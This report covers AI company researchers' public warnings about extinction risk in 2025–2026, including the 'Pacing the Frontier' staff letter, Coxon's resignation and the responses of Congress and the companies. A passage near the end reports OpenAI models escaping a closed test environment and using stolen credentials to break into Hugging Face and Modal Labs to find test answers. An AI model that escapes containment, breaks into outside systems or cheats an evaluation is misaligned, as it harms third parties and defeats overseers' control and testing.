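Nanda doubted that the alarm would be clear. Some people already called the situation madness and others denied it, and he thought a few more voices on one side would leave the public message just as unclear. Soares distinguished staff who say there is a lot of risk from staff who say "please shut everyone down including me". Several elected officials had told him they noticed that the second message was missing. Nanda agreed that the messages differed, but he doubted that a handful of safety researchers could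 add much when Hinton was already speaking out and the chief executives were not. He would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, called for such a shutdown.

Soares agreed that it might be hard to get fifty people, but said a dozen respected people within one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say, and eventually what its leaders could say. Nanda was "pretty on board" with changing opinion inside companies and proposed quieter methods, such as a widely shared internal memo or examples of alarming AI behaviour posted in popular staff channels. Soares agreed that these methods were probably better than speaking in public for a researcher with a low public profile.

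They also disagreed about podcasts and interviews. Soares thought that researchers who cheerfully discuss technical ideas, and never mention that they find the situation crazy, leave listeners believing that scientists have things under control. Nanda conceded that people who watched a recent interview of his might draw wrong conclusions. But he said that large companies let employees speak to the media on the condition that they are careful, and that communications staff often demand the right to edit a podcast. Someone who wasn't careful would probably lose permission to do interviews, and could be fired only if they kept doing them against instructions. He considered this ordinary corporate behaviour, and thought audiences should assume that anyone who represents a large company is holding something back.

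Soares thought that a company that silenced a researcher for a brief, friendly aside about the race would be keeping its alignment team for show, and that the researcher should consider leaving and saying why. Nanda replied that a media policy reveals little about the rest of a big organisation, since the press office and the people who decide how to train a model hardly overlap. Soares agreed that companies are incoherent in this way and suggested that researchers accept the first warning, then make senior managers decide whether they mean it.

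I think Nanda had the better argument about numbers, but his concession about the interview matters more for disclosure. What he conceded is close to the predictably misleading silence that Leahy and Gabe object to, and his remedy depends on the public giving less weight to what it hears.

In September 2026 he put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He said this in one of a series of videos that Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, recorded with current and former company researchers. It does not contradict what he wrote in 2025, when he refused to campaign for a ban but never claimed that the risk was small.

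### Anonymous surveys

A survey can collect estimates without staff having to take the risk of publishing their own. It can also give everyone the same question about a specific event and period, which removes much of the confusion in comparing Hinton's figure with Amodei's.

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In 2022 it wrote to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and about 740 replied, roughly one in six. The median answer was 5 percent for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, but 10 percent when the question was about humans losing control of AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be likelier than all of them together. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no individual was being inconsistent, but the wording seems to have shifted the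 answers a good deal. AI Impacts' 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, produced the same two medians.

Those results are out of date because AI has changed so much since. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting of leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People tend to enter these fields because they are worried, so the figures don't represent AI researchers in general. Comparing them with the older surveys is also risky because most such estimates define the outcome differently, as a reader of an earlier poll, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, pointed out.

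None of these surveys sampled the staff of frontier AI companies as a group, and no company appears to have published one that did. Outsiders have to rely on interviews. Qureshi describes a series of long off-the-record conversations with researchers at these companies, whose motives ranged from optimism about humanity's future to a belief in building a worthy successor to humanity. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh 2026) summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models can be safely released. "Many" might mean fifty people or a thousand. Axios also reported that Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, said more senior employees are generally more concerned. A staff survey that recorded seniority could check this in a week.

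A published survey would also create some common knowledge of how worried staff are. But employees still wouldn't know which colleagues to talk to, and a senator wouldn't know whom to call as a witness. Low response rates would remain a problem, because staff who are worried about AI risk and staff who are scornful of it may both be more likely to answer than everyone else.

Organisers can let staff sign a shared text and also add their own views. A July 2026 statement by company employees on pacing AI development let signers withhold their names or add a comment. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list, shows 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Only 70 signers, about 6 percent, took the easy opportunity to say more than the shared text by leaving a public comment.

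### Facts that would help to settle it

Much of this disagreement is empirical. Soares's case is stronger if a large share of staff privately want the race to stop and keep quiet because they think they are alone. If most staff agree with Nanda, or with the OpenAI employee who thought the odds were tiny, their silence mainly reflects what they believe, and full disclosure would show a divided workforce.

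The sides also disagree about what moves politicians. Soares credits blunt conversations, and says that congressional staff were receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023. His critic gives almost all the credit to the growing abilities of AI systems. Both factors changed over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. But researchers could test the two kinds of message on legislative staff, much as Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines on the public.

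Nanda expected speaking out to lead to lost influence and fewer interviews. Soares expected companies to back down if respected researchers stood firm, and cited Hubinger as someone who spoke bluntly and kept his job. Nanda was still at DeepMind when his own video came out, so giving a number does not necessarily end a career. The consequences of asking for one's employer to be shut down are much less clear.

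## Have joint statements or individual warnings had more effect?

More than a thousand staff at the frontier AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. On 8 September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI could kill everyone. The resignation attracted far more public attention, while the joint statement gave the companies a proposal they could endorse. It is hard to say how much either changed, because executives were already alarmed after AI models broke into outside companies' systems that July.

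### Governments and the 2023 sentence

The CAIS statement was short enough to read aloud in a speech, and at least two leaders did so. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the one that advises governments about climate change. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in a speech on 26 October. He also announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, though he told people not to lose sleep over the risk yet. The following week he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where countries including the United States and China signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for catastrophic harm.

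Britain was already moving in this direction. In April 2023 its government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, and Sunak had discussed existential threats with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei six days before CAIS published the statement. The European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021. The statement probably had more effect on what leaders felt able to say. Sunak might have sounded eccentric if he had raised human extinction on his own authority, but he could attribute the idea to hundreds of experts.

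The US Congress did less. Private forums on AI drew more than 60 senators and produced a framework but no law, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

### A letter that more than 1,300 staff could sign

"Pacing the Frontier" said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, meaning that AI systems would do much of the work of designing their successors. It warned of "a real risk" that capabilities would then grow faster than people could understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this research, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

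The list had 1,134 names on the first evening and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed, using headcounts from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced his figures:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | LinkedIn headcount |
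|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The shares are rough, because LinkedIn headcounts depend on what people put in their profiles. The Google figure is the least reliable, because Mowshowitz took the headcount to be DeepMind's, but akrolsmir's copy of the list includes people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. DeepMind's own share was probably lower. Even so, the numbers are far larger than in 2023, when 10 Anthropic and 15 OpenAI employees signed the CAIS statement.

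Most signers were not defying their employers, since both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signers still withheld their names, including some at Anthropic and OpenAI.

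Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and supported the letter, credited its wide appeal to careful drafting. The drafters asked for preparation and left the decision to slow down for later. They wrote "pace" rather than "pause" or "shutdown" and did not spell out how bad the worst outcomes might be. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, could therefore sign while saying he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. His colleague Leo Gao, who compared the race between companies to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and thought slowing down was necessary for survival, could sign too. Neel Nanda, who had refused to call for a ban in 2025, also signed and thought having the option to slow down was "obviously good". His prediction that fewer than 50 employees would ask for everyone to be shut down remains untested because the letter did not include that request.

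The news coverage was less careful. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. But according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause".

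### Soares and Mowshowitz on the wording

Nate Soares thought that the letter was decent by the standards of 2024 but that it still played down the danger. He went through it clause by clause, and Mowshowitz answered most of his points.

The letter opens by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares objected that experts disagreed over whether AI had a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening sentence was the letter's softest and wished it were stronger.

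Soares was encouraged by the next passage, on the risk of losing control as AI research speeds up. But he thought the phrase "to realize AI's potential" treated AI as a good thing that needed a little extra care, when its potential includes wiping people out. Mowshowitz found this criticism too harsh, though he would have preferred the wording "potential upside".

The signers gave three reasons why society might need to buy time, and Soares found fault with each. One was "emerging risks", which could mean today's models breaking out of test environments or machines replacing humanity. He suspected that readers would think of the first while many signers meant the second. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and the right choice. The other two reasons were to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Soares thought neither would do much against a self-improving superintelligence,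 and that mentioning them made the problem sound manageable by ordinary means. Mowshowitz thought they would help somewhat, and argued that people can first agree that such measures are necessary and later learn that they are insufficient.

Soares proposed saying instead that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz strongly agreed with that version but thought the letter would have lost many signatures if it had said "stop". He's probably right. An OpenAI employee who was proud to have signed wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping", and a company that had to endorse the word would have faced questions about its own training runs.

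Soares also disliked the reference to "work already underway" to monitor new models, which he read as a pretence that the companies had things under control. Mowshowitz saw the phrase as a pitch to the White House, which could treat the request as an extension of its existing policy. Despite his complaints, Soares was glad the letter existed and called it progress.

Readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether letters like this work. One argued that staff letters succeed when they pressure management, as when OpenAI employees demanded Altman's return as chief executive, and fail when the goal is to change national policy. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found them very useful. This reader wrote that officials know they can't judge which warnings matter, so a credible public signal helps them justify acting. Sunak's use of the CAIS statement fits the second view.

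### What two of the signers said in September

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger signed "Pacing the Frontier". Coxon's entry, hundreds of names down the list on akrolsmir's copy, gives only his name and employer, but both men said much more in public six weeks later.

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September and gave up his Anthropic equity. He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their language for the press. He thought neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood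 them but were "locked in a race to get there first".

Hubinger confirmed Coxon's account of what staff believe within hours, in the post that gave his estimate of more than 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years and that concern rose with seniority. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

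Axios reported more than 110 million views of Coxon's post that week, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, put the figure above 150 million. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so fewer people saw it than those figures suggest, and nobody knows how many of them it persuaded. A poll that asked the same question in August and October would be better evidence of persuasion.

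More staff joined in over the next two days, in posts collected by Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his own probability of literal extinction but found the current pace terrifying. These posts were direct replies to Coxon or Hubinger, so the two men probably prompted them. Soares had hoped for this effect when he said that a few respected people could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

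### The objections to Coxon

Forlini mainly complained that Coxon gave the public nothing to check or act on. Coxon published no emails or examples of negligence, named no project that should be shut down and proposed no law. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck, said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he had revealed nothing new about their practices. Another journalist, Taylor Lorenz, expected such general warnings to spread fear and lead to "terrible policy".

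This is a fair description of Coxon's thread. His clearest request was that other researchers consider calling for different conditions. The description is less fair to Hubinger, who said Anthropic lacked a plan for the problem his team works on. The company could rebut that by publishing a plan. Forlini also saw an advantage in Coxon's vagueness, because colleagues who feel uneasy but have no evidence of wrongdoing may find his example easier to follow.

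Other critics suspected marketing, as some had in 2023. This time Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon had already denied that his post was a stunt, and the suspicion is implausible in his case because he gave up his equity. The current employees who supported him had made no comparable sacrifice. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Zeteo asked in response whether he and his colleagues would do so once the company went public. Still, it would be poor marketing for a senior employee to announce, just before a share sale, that the company has no plan for controlling its future products.

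### What Congress did

In the days after Coxon's thread, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI, and Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. The Republican leaders who controlled the House showed no sign of urgency. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. Nanda had similarly worried about losing influence.

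Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton and two other experts (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). A week later, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

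The dates count against the strongest claim for Coxon's influence, which concerns a different bill. The News International credited him with bringing together senators from opposite sides of the AI debate, including the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, on a bill that would let regulators demand safety tests and block dangerous models. But only two days after the thread, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week, so they must have been working on it before he resigned. He may have added some urgency, but it did not last. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties had not agreed on a text.

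President Trump at first called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" on 13 September, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On 29 September he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In early December the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. This agreement was more concrete than anything Congress produced that autumn, but it was voluntary.

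### What the companies did

The weekend after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published an essay whose title borrowed the July letter's phrase. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier AI company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
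2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Altman and Musk responded favourably. Karpf himself questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and pointed out that the company calling for restraint was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

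In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He outlined legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems could improve themselves, but he still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported Amodei's call for states to remain free to pass stricter laws, but judged even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate".

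### The break-in at Hugging Face

A week before the July letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had found an unknown security flaw and used it to escape from a closed test environment onto the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. They also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

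Amodei said he changed his mind about the pace of AI because of the break-in and the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors. He did not cite Coxon or the letter as a reason. A chief executive has an obvious motive not to credit an employee who has just resigned in protest, but his reasons are plausible. Anthropic had been calling for a coordinated way to pause since June, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly favoured slowing down two days before Coxon's thread. With the letter, Amodei had a name for his plan and many colleagues who had publicly accepted the idea, but he might well have proposed something similar without it.

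Coxon attracted much more attention than the letter, and the break-in does not explain the difference. More than a thousand people signed the letter when the news was only a week old, while Coxon posted seven weeks after it. His plain language, the equity he gave up and a senior colleague's quick confirmation of what he said probably account for part of the difference. The public had also learned more by then. METR, which evaluates AI models, had published an investigation of the break-in in late August, and days before the thread Altman had joined other OpenAI leaders in warning about the pace of AI. Coxon also gave television interviews. If he had posted the same words in June, before anyone had heard of the break-in, they might have had no more effect than the resignations of earlier years.
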